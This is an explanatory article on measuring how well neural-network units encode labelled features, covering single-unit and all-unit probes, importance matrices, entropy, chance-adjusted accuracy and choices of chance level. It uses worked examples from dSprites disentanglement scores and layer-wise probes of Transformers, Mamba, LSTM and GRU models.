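# Measuring how well a network's units encode features: chance-adjusted accuracy, mutual information and probe weights

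## Units, features and probes

Probing tests what information the internal parts of a neural network carry. A network turns each input, such as an image or a sentence, into lists of numbers called representations. Each coordinate of a representation is a unit. A feature is a labelled property of the input that a unit may encode, such as the colour of an object or the sentiment of a sentence. Each feature has K classes. Colour might have K = 2 (blue and yellow) and sentiment K = 3 (positive, neutral and negative). To test whether a unit encodes a feature, researchers freeze the network, record the unit's value on many inputs, and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the class from those values. More accurate predictions are stronger evidence that the unit encodes the feature.

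It takes care to express the quality of predictions as a number that can be compared across units, features and networks, and inconsistent terminology adds to the difficulty. In *Measuring Disentanglement*, a review of scores for image models, Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020) call a unit a "code dimension" and a feature a "factor". People who work on language models often use "feature" for the unit itself and "concept" for the labelled property, as Zhang and Wang (2026) do in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*.

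### Two units and four kinds of image

*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz, 2023) describes a toy case small enough to work through by hand. The data are images of blue squares, blue circles, yellow squares and yellow circles, in equal numbers, so the two features, colour and shape, have two classes each. The network has two units.

| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
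|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 0 | 0 or 1 at random |
| Blue circle | 0 or 1 at random | 0 or 1 at random |
| Yellow square | 0 or 1 at random | 0 or 1 at random |
| Yellow circle | 1 | 0 or 1 at random |

Suppose there are 100 images of each kind. For colour, the best rule a probe can apply to unit 1 is "blue" for 0 and "yellow" for 1. This rule is right for all 100 blue squares, all 100 yellow circles and, on average, half of the blue circles and half of the yellow squares, which makes 300 images out of 400, or 75%. For shape, the best rule is "square" for 0 and "circle" for 1, which is also right for 75% of the images. On unit 2, every rule is right half the time. Someone guessing without access to the network would also be right half the time (the chance level), so 75% overstates what unit 1 encodes. Unit 1 is the best unit for both colour and shape, even though it encodes neither properly.

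Unit 2 is a noise unit, whose value varies independently of the input. A dead unit has the same value on every input. Neither carries any information about the input, and some writers use one term for both. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, apply "dead" to any unit that is irrelevant to the features, which would include noise units. The distinction is useful because a dead unit can be identified without labels, by its lack of variance, whereas a noise unit looks like a working one until someone probes it. In practice, researchers often use a variance threshold to decide which units are dead. For one of their scores, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, drop every unit with a variance below 0.05.

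### Probes on one unit and probes on all of them

The toy case used single-unit probes, which each take one unit as input. A probe can also take all the units at once, and may then detect a feature that no single unit encodes.

Mahon and colleagues illustrate this with exclusive or (XOR), the rule that gives 1 when two inputs differ and 0 when they agree. Suppose that in another network unit 1 is a coin flip, and unit 2 equals unit 1 for blue images and is its opposite for yellow ones. Either unit alone is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the colour, so a single-unit probe cannot use it to predict colour. Together the units determine the colour, since they are equal for blue images and different for yellow ones, but the all-unit probe has to be non-linear to use this. A linear probe compares a weighted sum of the units' values with a threshold, which amounts to drawing a straight line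 on a graph with the two units as axes. The blue images sit at two opposite corners of a square on this graph and the yellow images at the other two, so no straight line can separate the colours. A small neural network can separate them because it can draw a bent line.

The direction in which an object faces is a more natural example than XOR. A unit that encodes this angle as a single number must jump from 360 degrees back to 0. A network can avoid the jump by using two units, one for the sine of the angle and one for the cosine. The cosine is the same at 60 and 300 degrees, and the sine is the same at 60 and 120, but together they determine the angle. A low score for each unit alone would be correct, but it would be wrong to conclude from those scores that the network doesn't encode the direction.

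Any probe should be scored on held-out data, meaning inputs not used to train it. Real units seldom take just two values. If a noise unit had a different random value on every image, a flexible probe, such as a deep decision tree, could memorise the colour that went with each value and reach 100% on the training images but only 50% on new ones. Eastwood and Williams divide 200,000 computer-generated images of a teapot into 160,000 for training, 20,000 for validation and 20,000 for testing. They use the validation images to choose the probe's settings, such as the depth of its trees, so that the test images play no part in that choice.

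A good score on held-out data shows that the unit carries information about the feature, but testing whether the network uses that information requires a different kind of experiment. For example, *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) pairs probing with steering, which means changing a unit's value and measuring the effect on the model's output.

### How well, and in which units

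A network can fall short on colour in two ways. It may encode colour so poorly that even a probe on all units often gets it wrong, or it may encode colour well but spread the information over many units. The level is how well the network encodes a feature, and the distribution is which units encode it. Either can change without the other. In the toy network, the level for colour is 75%, and all of the information lies in unit 1. If further training made unit 1 match colour perfectly, the level would rise to 100% and the distribution would stay the same. If unit 2 then became a copy of unit 1, the distribution would change while the level stayed at 100%.

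Eastwood and Williams score the level and the distribution separately. Informativeness, a probe's prediction error, measures the level. Disentanglement (how far each unit's importance is concentrated on one feature) and completeness (how far each feature's importance is concentrated on one unit) describe the distribution. Carbonneau and colleagues make the same division but call the three scores explicitness, modularity and compactness. The level depends on the probe. In the XOR network, a non-linear probe recovers colour every time and a linear probe can't, so we can't say how well the network encodes colour without specifying the kind of probe.

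Many scores give one number for both questions. For each feature, the separated attribute predictability (SAP) score subtracts the second-best unit's score from the best unit's. For colour in the toy network, using raw accuracy, that is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. Scores of 1.00 and 0.75 would also give 0.25, although those units encode the feature much better. A gap of zero is even more ambiguous because, as Carbonneau and colleagues point out, it may mean that neither unit encodes the feature or that both encode it well.

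### The importance matrix

A natural way to keep all of this information is to write down one number for each pair of unit and feature, saying how much the unit matters for the feature. The result is an importance matrix. Eastwood and Williams put the units in rows and the features in columns; Locatello and colleagues do the reverse, which is a nuisance when comparing formulas. With single-unit accuracy as the measure of importance, and units in rows, the toy network has this matrix:

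| | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Unit 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Each row shows what one unit encodes, and each column shows which units encode one feature. The size of the entries relates to the level of encoding, and how the total of a row or column is divided among its entries relates to the distribution. The bottom row looks suspicious because a unit of pure noise has two thirds of the importance of the unit that carries all the information.

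There are three common ways of filling the matrix. Single-unit accuracy, as above, needs one probe for every entry. Mutual information measures how much knowing the unit's value reduces uncertainty about the feature, on average, in bits. It needs no probe, but the values of a continuous unit have to be sorted into bins (Locatello and colleagues use 20 bins and 10,000 images). Probe weights come from a linear probe trained on all units, and each entry is the size of the unit's coefficient. Eastwood and Williams introduced the matrix in this form, after rescaling every unit to the same variance to make the coefficients comparable. They also have a version for random forests (collections of decision trees), where the entry depends on how often the trees split on the unit.

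For ten units and five features, the size of the teapot experiment, single-unit accuracy requires fifty probes and probe weights require five. More importantly, accuracy and mutual information are computed for each unit separately, so both units in the XOR network appear uninformative. *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition* (2021) criticizes the usual scores in general for comparing units one at a time and ignoring how they interact. A probe weight depends on all the units in the probe. This can help, but it also means that a unit's entry can change because of what another unit encodes.

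To score the whole network, one has to reduce the matrix to a single number, for instance by taking gaps between the largest entries or by measuring how evenly the values in a row are spread. Locatello and colleagues treat filling the matrix and reducing it as independent steps and try every combination, such as a matrix of mutual information with the formula that Eastwood and Williams designed for probe weights. So when two scores disagree, the cause may be the entries or the formula.

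### Entropy in bits

The "uncertainty" in the definition of mutual information has an exact meaning, entropy. If the classes of a feature have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_2 p_k ,$$

where a class of probability zero contributes nothing. With logarithms to base 2 the result is in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the uncertainty that one yes-or-no question settles. A coin that lands heads 75% of the time is easier to predict, and has an entropy of 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 ≈ 0.811 bits. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. The middle value recurs in the toy case. Before looking at any unit, colour is a fair coin; once unit 1 is known, colour is a 75/25 coin, and 0.811 bits of uncertainty remain.

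In the data of Mueller and colleagues, the topic of a sentence is a feature with four classes: news, science, fantasy and other. If the four were equally common, the entropy would be 2 bits, because one yes-or-no question narrows four classes to two and a second identifies the class. Suppose instead that half of the sentences were news, a quarter science, and an eighth each fantasy and other. Asking "is it news?", then "is it science?", then "is it fantasy?" would take one question half of the time, two a quarter of the time and three otherwise. The average is 1.75 questions, and the formula also gives 1.75 bits.

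Entropy is highest, at log₂ K, when all K classes are equally likely. Features with more classes can therefore have more entropy, but dividing by log₂ K puts every result between 0 and 1 so they can be compared. Eastwood and Williams do this by taking logarithms to base K. They also apply entropy to the rows of the importance matrix. Dividing the entries in a row by their total makes them add up to 1, like probabilities, and their entropy then measures how widely the unit's importance is spread.

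### From image models to sparse autoencoders

Most of these measures come from research on disentangled representations, which aims for a network in which changing one property of the input changes only one unit, or one small group of units. The typical model is a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a few numbers (often ten), the units, and rebuilds the image from them. For a long time, people judged the result by altering one unit and looking at how the rebuilt image changed. Numerical scores began to appear around 2017, and the matrix-based ones followed within about a year. The standard image collections made this easier because they are largely artificial or made under controlled conditions, so properties such as position, size and colour are known for every image without separate labelling.

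Researchers now use the same measures to evaluate sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which break down the internal activations of language models. A language model represents more concepts than it has units, so several unrelated concepts have to share each unit. Because of this sharing, called superposition, a probe on one of the model's own units may detect several unrelated concepts. SAEs address this problem by rewriting the model's activations in terms of a much larger set of new units, only a few of which are active on any given input. Researchers hope that each new unit stands for one concept. Zhang and Wang evaluate SAEs with between 4,000 and 128,000 units.

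Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, set out the standard construction. Let $a$ be the list of activations at some point in the language model. An encoder computes the new units $f$, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from them:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a unit is either off or positive. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to minimise the squared difference between $a$ and $\hat a$ plus a penalty on the total activity of the units. The penalty makes the autoencoder sparse, because switching a unit on helps only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the penalty. Some variants drop the penalty and keep only the k units with the largest values. Each unit has its own column in the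 decoder matrix, a fixed direction that it adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its value. Units that never switch on across the evaluation data are called dead, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso count them as wasted capacity.

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model represents, so researchers can't know every label in advance, as the image researchers did. They can instead pick properties that people can label and look for them among the units. Mueller and colleagues use artificial sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject, and build an importance matrix of SAE units against those four features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes SAEBench as the de facto standard test suite for SAEs. The suite includes sparse probing, in which a linear classifier has to predict an attribute such as language or profession from only k of the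 SAE's units. With k = 1 this is a single-unit probe, and the unit is chosen from the whole SAE, which has about 65,000 units in the case Chanin uses to check the suite for random noise.

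## Raw accuracy and chance-adjusted accuracy

Suppose one probe predicts colour correctly 60% of the time and another predicts position correctly 50% of the time. To compare them, we need to know how many colours and positions there are. If there are two equally common colours, a guesser would be right half the time, so the colour probe has gained 10 points over guessing. If there are ten equally common positions, a guesser would be right a tenth of the time, so the position probe has gained 40. Chance-adjusted accuracy puts both on one scale by dividing the gain over guessing by the largest gain possible. With $a$ for raw accuracy and $r$ for the chance level, it is

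$$A = \frac{a - r}{1 - r} .$$

Chance-adjusted accuracy is 0 at the chance level, 1 for perfect prediction and negative for a probe that does worse than guessing. The colour probe gets 0.10/0.50 = 0.20 and the position probe gets 0.40/0.90 ≈ 0.44, so the position probe has the higher adjusted accuracy despite its lower raw accuracy.

We can derive the formula by imagining a probe that is always right on a fraction $A$ of the inputs and performs at chance on the rest. Its raw accuracy would be $a = A + (1 - A)r$, and solving for $A$ gives the expression above. Unit 1 in the toy network fits this description exactly. It determines the colour of half of the images and leaves a 50% chance of being right on the rest, so its raw accuracy of 0.75 becomes an adjusted accuracy of 0.50. Real units seldom divide the inputs so neatly. For them, an adjusted accuracy of 0.50 means that the probe is right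 as often as one that is always right on half of the inputs and at chance on the others.

The amount by which raw accuracy overstates adjusted accuracy is

$$a - A = \frac{a(1 - r) - (a - r)}{1 - r} = \frac{r(1 - a)}{1 - r} .$$

The overstatement is proportional to the error rate, $1 - a$, so it falls to zero as accuracy approaches 1. It also grows with the chance level. When all K classes are equally common, $r = 1/K$ and the overstatement is $(1 - a)/(K - 1)$. With two classes, this equals the error rate, which is 0.40 for the colour probe. For a probe that is right half the time, the overstatement is 0.25 with three classes, 0.056 with ten and 0.013 with forty.

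### When many classes inflate accuracy

When classes are balanced, raw accuracy favors features with few classes, because their chance accuracy is higher. Let $p_k$ be the fraction of inputs in class $k$ and $q_k$ the fraction for which the probe answers $k$. If the answers are independent of the true class, the expected accuracy is $\sum_k p_k q_k$. With $K$ balanced classes, every $p_k$ is $1/K$, so this sum is $1/K$ whatever the probe answers. A unit that encodes nothing about a feature with many classes can therefore get a high score only if the classes are unequal or the probe's answers are not independent of the true classes on the scored data.

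Suppose one of a feature's ten classes covers 91% of the inputs and the others cover 1% each. A probe that always names the common class is right 91% of the time. If we adjusted for chance with $r = 1/10$, one over the number of classes, this probe would score 0.90 without using the unit at all. Bracket counts in Python code are a real example of unequal classes. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained linear probes to predict how many brackets were open at each point. Only 7 of the 16 possible counts occurred in 2,000 chunks of code, and low counts were by far the most common. Probes on the input layers of two language models were already right 86% and 82% of the time. Jiang warns against interpreting the absolute level of these scores.

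Independence fails when someone uses the same inputs to match unit values to classes and to score the result. Suppose someone tests a noise unit on 1,600 images for a feature with 40 balanced classes. They sort the images by the unit's value into 40 bins of 40 images each, and predict the most common class in each bin. On average each class appears once in a bin, but the most common one appears three or four times by chance, so the predictions are right on about 9% of these images, compared with 2.5% on new images. With two classes and two bins of 800 images, the same procedure gives about 51.4%, compared with 50% on new images. The inflation is worse with many classes because each combination of bin and class has fewer images. Adjusting with $r = 1/40$ doesn't remove it, because $a$ itself is inflated. Scoring the matching on held-out images avoids the problem, and using enough images makes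 it negligible.

### When the adjustment changes a ranking

For a single feature, $r$ is the same for every unit, so adjusted accuracy increases linearly with raw accuracy, with slope $1/(1 - r)$. Both measures therefore rank the units in the same order, and the adjustment is unnecessary for finding the best unit for one feature or the best layer for one task.

Adjusting for chance does change the gaps between units' accuracies. The gaps double for a feature with two balanced classes and grow by less than 3% for one with forty, which affects any score built from gaps, such as SAP. Ratios also change. On the two-class feature, raw accuracies of 0.75 and 0.60 have a ratio of 1.25, but the adjusted accuracies, 0.50 and 0.20, have a ratio of 2.5.

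Features with different chance levels can change places. It helps to rewrite the formula in terms of errors, as $1 - A = (1 - a)/(1 - r)$, which is the probe's error rate divided by the guesser's. Suppose that feature 1 has the higher raw accuracy, $a_1 > a_2$. It falls behind feature 2 after adjustment exactly when

$$\frac{1 - a_1}{1 - a_2} > \frac{1 - r_1}{1 - r_2} .$$

The left side is below 1, so the right side must be too, which requires $r_1 > r_2$. A feature can therefore lose its lead only to one with a lower chance level, which means one with more classes if the classes are balanced.

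Researchers often average over features to compare whole networks. If two networks differ by $\Delta a_f$ in raw accuracy on feature $f$, their average adjusted accuracies over $F$ features differ by

$$\frac{1}{F} \sum_f \frac{\Delta a_f}{1 - r_f} .$$

The adjustment gives each difference a weight of $1/(1 - r_f)$, which is 2 for a feature with two balanced classes, 1.5 for three and about 1.03 for forty. Since all the weights are positive, a network that is better on every feature still ranks higher. The order can change only when each network is better on some features, and the adjustment then favours the network that is better on the features with few classes.

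### Single-neuron classification

Mahon and colleagues build this adjustment into a score called single-neuron classification (SNC), which measures how well each feature can be read from one unit. The calculation has five steps.

1. Assign a different unit to each feature.
2. Sort the values of the assigned unit into K bins, one for each class of the feature.
3. Calculate $a$, the fraction of images whose bin matches their class.
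4. Calculate $r$ as the sum of the squared class frequencies, which is $1/K$ for balanced classes, and adjust $a$ with it.
5. Replace a negative result with zero.

The score for a network is the average over features.

Most scores pair each feature with whichever unit is most informative about it, so one unit can represent several features. SNC's first step instead assigns each feature a different unit, choosing the assignment that maximises the total mutual information between features and their units. Suppose that unit 1 carries 0.9 bits about colour and 0.6 about size, and unit 2 carries 0.1 bits about colour and 0.5 about size. Unit 1 is more informative about both features, but SNC assigns it to colour and unit 2 to size, because this totals 1.4 bits and the opposite assignment totals only 0.7. With ten units and five features there are 30,240 possible assignments, and the Kuhn–Munkres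 algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. In the toy network, where unit 1 is the best unit for both colour and shape, one of the two features is assigned the noise unit and scores zero.

Mahon and colleagues show that such conflicts also occur in trained networks. On 3dshapes, a collection of computer-generated images of coloured objects, object size and object colour had the same best unit. They give ten more examples from three image collections. The one-to-one rule is a reasonable way to test for the ideal of one unit per feature, but under it a low SNC for a feature may mean either that no unit encodes the feature well or that the unit that does was assigned to another feature. The rule also adds up mutual information in bits, so a feature with 32 balanced classes can contribute up to 5 bits, while one with three classes can contribute at most 1.58. When two features compete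 for a unit, this can favour the one with more classes. Mahon and colleagues note that another measure of informativeness could replace mutual information.

The binning rule is less clear. The definition gives each image a "bin index after alignment" but doesn't specify whether the bins have equal widths or equal numbers of images, or how they correspond to classes. For position, the bins could follow the order of the unit's values, possibly reversed. Shapes have no natural order, so someone has to choose which bin stands for which shape, and if they use the scored images to choose, the score will be slightly too high. The effect is small on a large collection. With all 737,280 images of dSprites, the collection discussed below, letting each of 40 equal bins predict its most common class would raise a noise unit's accuracy from 2.5% to about 2.7%.

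Replacing negative scores with zero avoids having to interpret a negative amount of encoding, but it introduces a small upward bias. A noise unit scored on 100 images of a two-class feature will be a little above 50% about as often as it is a little below. Its adjusted scores average zero, but the average rises to about 0.04 when the negative ones are replaced with zero. The replacement also gives all units below chance the same score, so adjusted accuracy no longer preserves their order.

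### Five features of dSprites

dSprites consists of simple black-and-white images of one object that varies in shape (3 classes), size (6), orientation (40), horizontal position x (32) and vertical position y (32). It has one image for each combination, 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 in all, so the classes are balanced and the chance level for each feature is $1/K$. The range from 3 to 40 classes makes it a good test of whether the adjustment matters in practice.

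The appendix to Mahon and colleagues' paper gives scores for each feature in five runs of several models. The first model is β-VAE, a variational autoencoder with a stronger than usual penalty meant to make its units vary independently. These are its scores in the first run, in percent. The adjusted scores were calculated for this report from the raw scores and do not appear in the paper.

| Feature | Classes | Chance level | Raw accuracy | Adjusted accuracy |
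|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 3 | 33.3 | 52.2 | 28.3 |
| Vertical position (y) | 32 | 3.1 | 46.8 | 45.1 |
| Size | 6 | 16.7 | 44.8 | 33.8 |
| Horizontal position (x) | 32 | 3.1 | 40.8 | 38.9 |
| Orientation | 40 | 2.5 | 7.3 | 5.0 |

After adjustment, shape drops from first place to fourth, and horizontal position moves from fourth to second. In the inequality above, the ratio of the error rates for shape and y is 0.478/0.532 = 0.90, while the ratio of the guessers' error rates is 0.667/0.969 = 0.69. Shape has the highest raw accuracy in all five runs and comes third or fourth in each of them after adjustment.

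The scores in the appendix are evidently raw. They average 33.5 over the five features and five runs, but adjusting them for chance before averaging gives 24.8, exactly the SNC that Mahon and colleagues report for β-VAE in their main results. A reader who took the appendix scores for SNC values would conclude that this model encodes shape better than position in single units, when it actually encodes position better.

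The adjustment removes the credit for guessing, but it doesn't make features equally hard to predict. Accuracy treats a near miss as a complete miss, so dividing a continuous property into finer classes makes it harder to predict. Suppose a unit indicates an object's position to within one class, and the true class is equally likely to be the indicated class, the one before it or the one after it. With 32 classes, the best probe is right a third of the time away from the edges, and $A$ is about 0.31. If we merge the classes in pairs to make 16, the probe is right two thirds of the time and $A$ rises to about 0.64, although the unit hasn't changed. Position's lead over shape in the table is therefore striking, because position has far more classes to confuse. The low score for orientation is harder to interpret, since some of its errors may be near misses among the 40 angles.

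### Six models on the same images

Adjusting for chance changes the ranking of the features but not of the models. The next table gives the same scores for all six models in the appendix, averaged over features and runs. β-TCVAE and FactorVAE add penalties for statistical dependence between units. PartedVAE can be trained with or without labelled images, and WeakDE uses a small number of them.

| Model | Raw mean | Adjusted mean | Published SNC |
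|---|---|---|---|
| β-TCVAE | 49.3 | 41.3 | 41.3 |
| β-VAE | 33.5 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| PartedVAE, some labels | 28.4 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| PartedVAE, no labels | 25.8 | 16.1 | 16.1 |
| FactorVAE | 24.3 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| WeakDE | 16.3 | 5.4 | 5.8 |

The adjusted means match the published ones for five models, which is further evidence that the appendix scores are raw. The small discrepancy for WeakDE has no obvious explanation. It can't come from replacing negative adjusted scores with zero, because none of the individual scores is below its chance level.

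The order of the six models is the same in every column. FactorVAE and PartedVAE without labels are the closest to switching order. PartedVAE is ahead by 14 points of raw accuracy on horizontal position and by smaller amounts on vertical position and orientation, while FactorVAE is ahead by 14 points on size and by half a point on shape. The adjustment gives more weight to size than to position because size has fewer classes, so PartedVAE's overall lead shrinks from 1.4 points to 0.9. If FactorVAE had led on size by between about 18 and 21 points, PartedVAE would have been ahead overall on raw accuracy and FactorVAE on adjusted accuracy. Neither gap means much, because both are smaller than the standard deviations of the published scores across runs, which are 1.8 for FactorVAE and 4.5 for PartedVAE.

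Adjusting for chance changes the gaps between models more than their order. Guessing would give a raw mean of 11.75 on these five features, so chance accounts for most of WeakDE's 16.3. β-TCVAE appears to do three times as well as WeakDE on raw accuracy, but it does between seven and eight times as well after the adjustment.

Adjusting only some of the numbers in a comparison is a more serious problem. Mahon and colleagues list SNC next to the accuracy of a linear probe and of a small neural network, both trained on all the units. Recalculating the averages for β-VAE and β-TCVAE on dSprites shows that the SNC row is adjusted and the other two are raw. For β-TCVAE, the published figures are 41.3 for SNC and 49.5 for the linear probe, so access to all the units seems to help by about 8 points. The figures are 49.3 and 49.5 if both are raw, and 41.3 and 43.6 if both are adjusted, so most of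 the apparent benefit comes from the missing adjustment. For β-VAE, the gap falls from 21 points to 13 but remains substantial.

Adjusting for chance affects the comparison with the neural network much less. It lowers the neural network's score for β-VAE only from 89.4 to 89.1, because raw accuracy overstates a probe's performance only slightly when the probe makes few errors. Mahon and colleagues' main conclusion from these results is that the units together carry far more information about the features than the assigned single units do, and this therefore still holds when the scores are adjusted consistently.

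### Layers compared on tasks with 2, 6 and 11 classes

The same problem arises with all-unit probes when researchers compare tasks. Jiang trained small four-layer networks on three artificial tasks and fitted a linear probe to each layer to find where the answer becomes readable. In the parity task, the network tracks whether the number of ones so far in a string of zeros and ones is odd or even, so there are two classes. In the permutation task, it tracks the combined effect of a series of rearrangements of three objects, which has six possible values. In the bracket task, it predicts how deeply the current position is nested, from 0 to 10, so there are eleven classes.

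Jiang compared a Transformer, which can look back over the whole sequence at every layer, with four networks that update a running state (Mamba, Mamba-2, LSTM and GRU). On parity and permutations, the answer seemed to become readable only at the last layer in Mamba, LSTM and GRU, while the Transformer built it up gradually. On brackets, the answer was almost perfectly readable from the Transformer's first layer, and the other networks took longer. Jiang calls this a reversal. However, the profiles for the three tasks might differ merely because the tasks have different numbers of classes. With balanced classes, chance accuracy is about 50% for parity, 17% for permutations and 9% for brackets.

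Jiang reran the probes with chance-adjusted accuracy, using chance levels of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/11. Each combination of task and architecture had four training runs. The average adjusted accuracies at the most informative layers were as follows:

| Architecture | Parity, layer 1 | Parity, layer 3 | Permutations, layer 1 | Permutations, layer 3 | Brackets, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.99 |
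| Mamba | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| LSTM | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| GRU | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

On brackets, every architecture was within half a point of 1.00 by the second layer. Jiang concludes that the reversal holds "as a mean effect", with exceptions. The Transformer's score for parity at layer 3 ranged from 0.27 to 0.95 across the four runs. The GRU's average of 0.43 at layer 1 comes mainly from one run that reached 1.00, while the other three were between 0.21 and 0.25.

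The chance level is fixed within a task, so the adjustment cannot change the order of the layers or the architectures there. It can change comparisons between tasks, and it changes one of them. Converted back to raw accuracy, the first-layer scores of the four architectures other than the GRU are about 55% on parity and between 28% and 32% on permutations, which makes parity look more readable. After adjustment, all four score slightly higher on permutations.

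The evidence is stronger for a difference between tasks than for a reversal between architectures. All five architectures become readable much earlier on brackets than on the other two tasks, and no plausible correction for class count would remove that gap. The Transformer is ahead of Mamba and the LSTM at layer 1 on brackets, but it is also ahead of them at layer 3 on parity, and its profile on permutations is close to Mamba's.

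The chance level of 1/11 for brackets is questionable because the eleven depths are not equally common. When Jiang shuffled the labels between sequences, probes scored 24%, well above 1/11 (about 9%). With 24% as the chance level, the LSTM's first-layer score on brackets falls from 0.73 to about 0.68 and Mamba's from 0.81 to about 0.77, while the Transformer's stays at 0.99. The conclusion therefore holds.

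Another way to deal with class counts is to compare tasks that have the same number of classes. Jiang compared running totals that wrap around after 2, 3 or 4 values with tasks in which the network has to remember which of 2, 3 or 4 types of bracket was opened last. Each network's summary score is higher when the adjusted accuracy rises at an earlier layer. Mamba scored 0.33, 0.24 and 0.24 on the running totals, and 0.69, 0.70 and 0.72 on the bracket types. The number of classes is the same within each pair, so it can't account for these gaps. The Transformers did not learn the running totals well enough for a similar comparison.

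Jiang also used the grouping of tasks to predict how early the answer would become readable on three new tasks. None of the three predictions held for both the Transformer and Mamba, and Jiang abandoned the claim that the grouping is predictive.

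## Choosing the chance level

When the classes are balanced, the chance level is $1/K$ for any guesser who gets no information from the unit. When they are unequal, it depends on what the guesser knows about the class frequencies and how they use it. As before, $p_k$ is the fraction of inputs in class $k$, and $q_k$ is the fraction for which the probe answers $k$. There are five common ways of setting $r$:

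- Uniform guessing names every class equally often, so $r = 1/K$.
- The best constant answer is the most common class every time, so $r = \max_k p_k$.
- Proportional guessing names each class as often as it occurs, so $r = \sum_k p_k^2$. SNC uses this one.
- In Cohen's kappa, the guesser names each class as often as the probe does, so $r = \sum_k p_k q_k$. Kappa is the adjusted accuracy with this $r$. It began as a measure of agreement between two people who sort the same items into categories.
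- Label shuffling estimates $r$ by experiment. The researcher reassigns the true labels to the inputs at random, scores the probe's answers against them, and averages over many shuffles.

### A constant unit and an informative unit

Suppose a feature has two classes, with 900 inputs in one and 100 in the other, and a unit has the same value on all 1,000 inputs. A probe does best by always predicting the more common class, which gives $a = 0.90$. The unit carries no information about the feature, so its adjusted accuracy should be 0.

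Now take a second unit that is active on 80 of the 100 rare inputs and on 100 of the 900 common ones. A probe that answers "rare" whenever this unit is active is right on 880 inputs, so $a = 0.88$. The five chance levels treat the two units very differently:

| Chance level | Constant unit: $r$ | Constant unit: $A$ | Informative unit: $r$ | Informative unit: $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
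| Proportional guessing | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| Best constant answer | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.20 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.90 | 0 | 0.756 | 0.51 |
| Label shuffling | 0.90 | 0 | 0.756 | 0.51 |

A constant unit can score above chance under both uniform and proportional guessing, because both sometimes guess the rare class. In general, $1/K \le \sum_k p_k^2 \le \max_k p_k$, with equality when the classes are balanced, so uniform guessing is the most lenient of the three baselines and always guessing the most common class is the strictest.

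Using the best constant answer as the chance level correctly gives the constant unit a score of 0 but gives the informative unit a negative score. The negative score is fair if the question is whether the probe makes fewer errors than someone who ignores the unit, but misleading if the question is whether the unit encodes the feature. Kappa scores both units sensibly and reverses their order, ranking the informative unit higher. The other formulas can't do this because they use the same $r$ for every unit, whereas kappa's $r$ depends on the probe's answers.

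A probe trained only for accuracy would not detect the informative unit's information. When the unit is active, the input is still more likely to be common (100 cases) than rare (80), so the most accurate rule is to ignore the unit. Kappa would then be 0 as well. To detect the information, one has to weight errors on the rare class more heavily in training.

Kappa changes with the class frequencies even if the unit doesn't, which makes it awkward for comparing datasets where those frequencies differ. If the classes were equally common and the informative unit's response rate for each class stayed the same, its kappa would be 0.69 instead of 0.51.

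### Shuffling before or after training

Shuffling the labels after training, as in the table, gives kappa's $r$ on average. Researchers can also shuffle the labels before training and fit a new probe to them. With no pattern to learn, a probe trained for accuracy will usually predict the most common class, so $r$ is close to the accuracy of always guessing that class.

Refitting the probe reproduces any inflation the procedure introduces. In the earlier example with 40 classes, a noise unit reached about 9% because the same images were used for both matching and scoring. Repeating the matching on shuffled labels would also give about 9%, so using that value as $r$ removes the inflation.

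### When proportional guessing is right

In SNC, an image's bin is the probe's answer, so $q_k$ is the fraction of images in bin $k$. If every bin is the same size as its class, then $q_k = p_k$ and kappa's $r$ becomes $\sum_k p_k^2$, which makes proportional guessing exactly the right baseline. With the 90/10 split, the bin for the common class would hold 900 images and the other would hold 100. On average, a noise unit would be right on 82% of the images and have an adjusted accuracy of 0.

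Other bin sizes can give misleading scores. If both bins held 500 images, even a unit that separated the classes perfectly would put 400 images of the common class in the wrong bin. Its accuracy would be 0.60, below the chance level of 0.82, so its SNC would be zero. If the bins had equal widths and a few extreme values stretched the range, almost all the images could fall into one bin, and a noise unit could get an SNC close to 0.44. These problems don't affect the dSprites results, because the classes there are balanced and bins with equal numbers of images are the right size.

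A different problem arises when all the scored inputs belong to one class. Mahon and colleagues test whether probes recognise new combinations of features by, for example, leaving all small squares out of the training data and testing only on them. Every test image then has the same shape, so the best constant answer and proportional guessing both have $r = 1$, and the adjustment divides by zero. Kappa is 0 for any probe that makes a mistake, because its $r$ equals $a$. The chance level therefore has to come from uniform guessing or from class frequencies in other data. In the main text, they call $r$ "the chance agreement" and give no formula for this case.

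### A benchmark that uses the best constant answer

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) measures the accuracy of whole transformers instead of probes, but it also has to compare tasks with different chance levels. It uses the adjustment formula with the accuracy of the best constant answer as the chance level, so a model that ignores its input scores at most 0.

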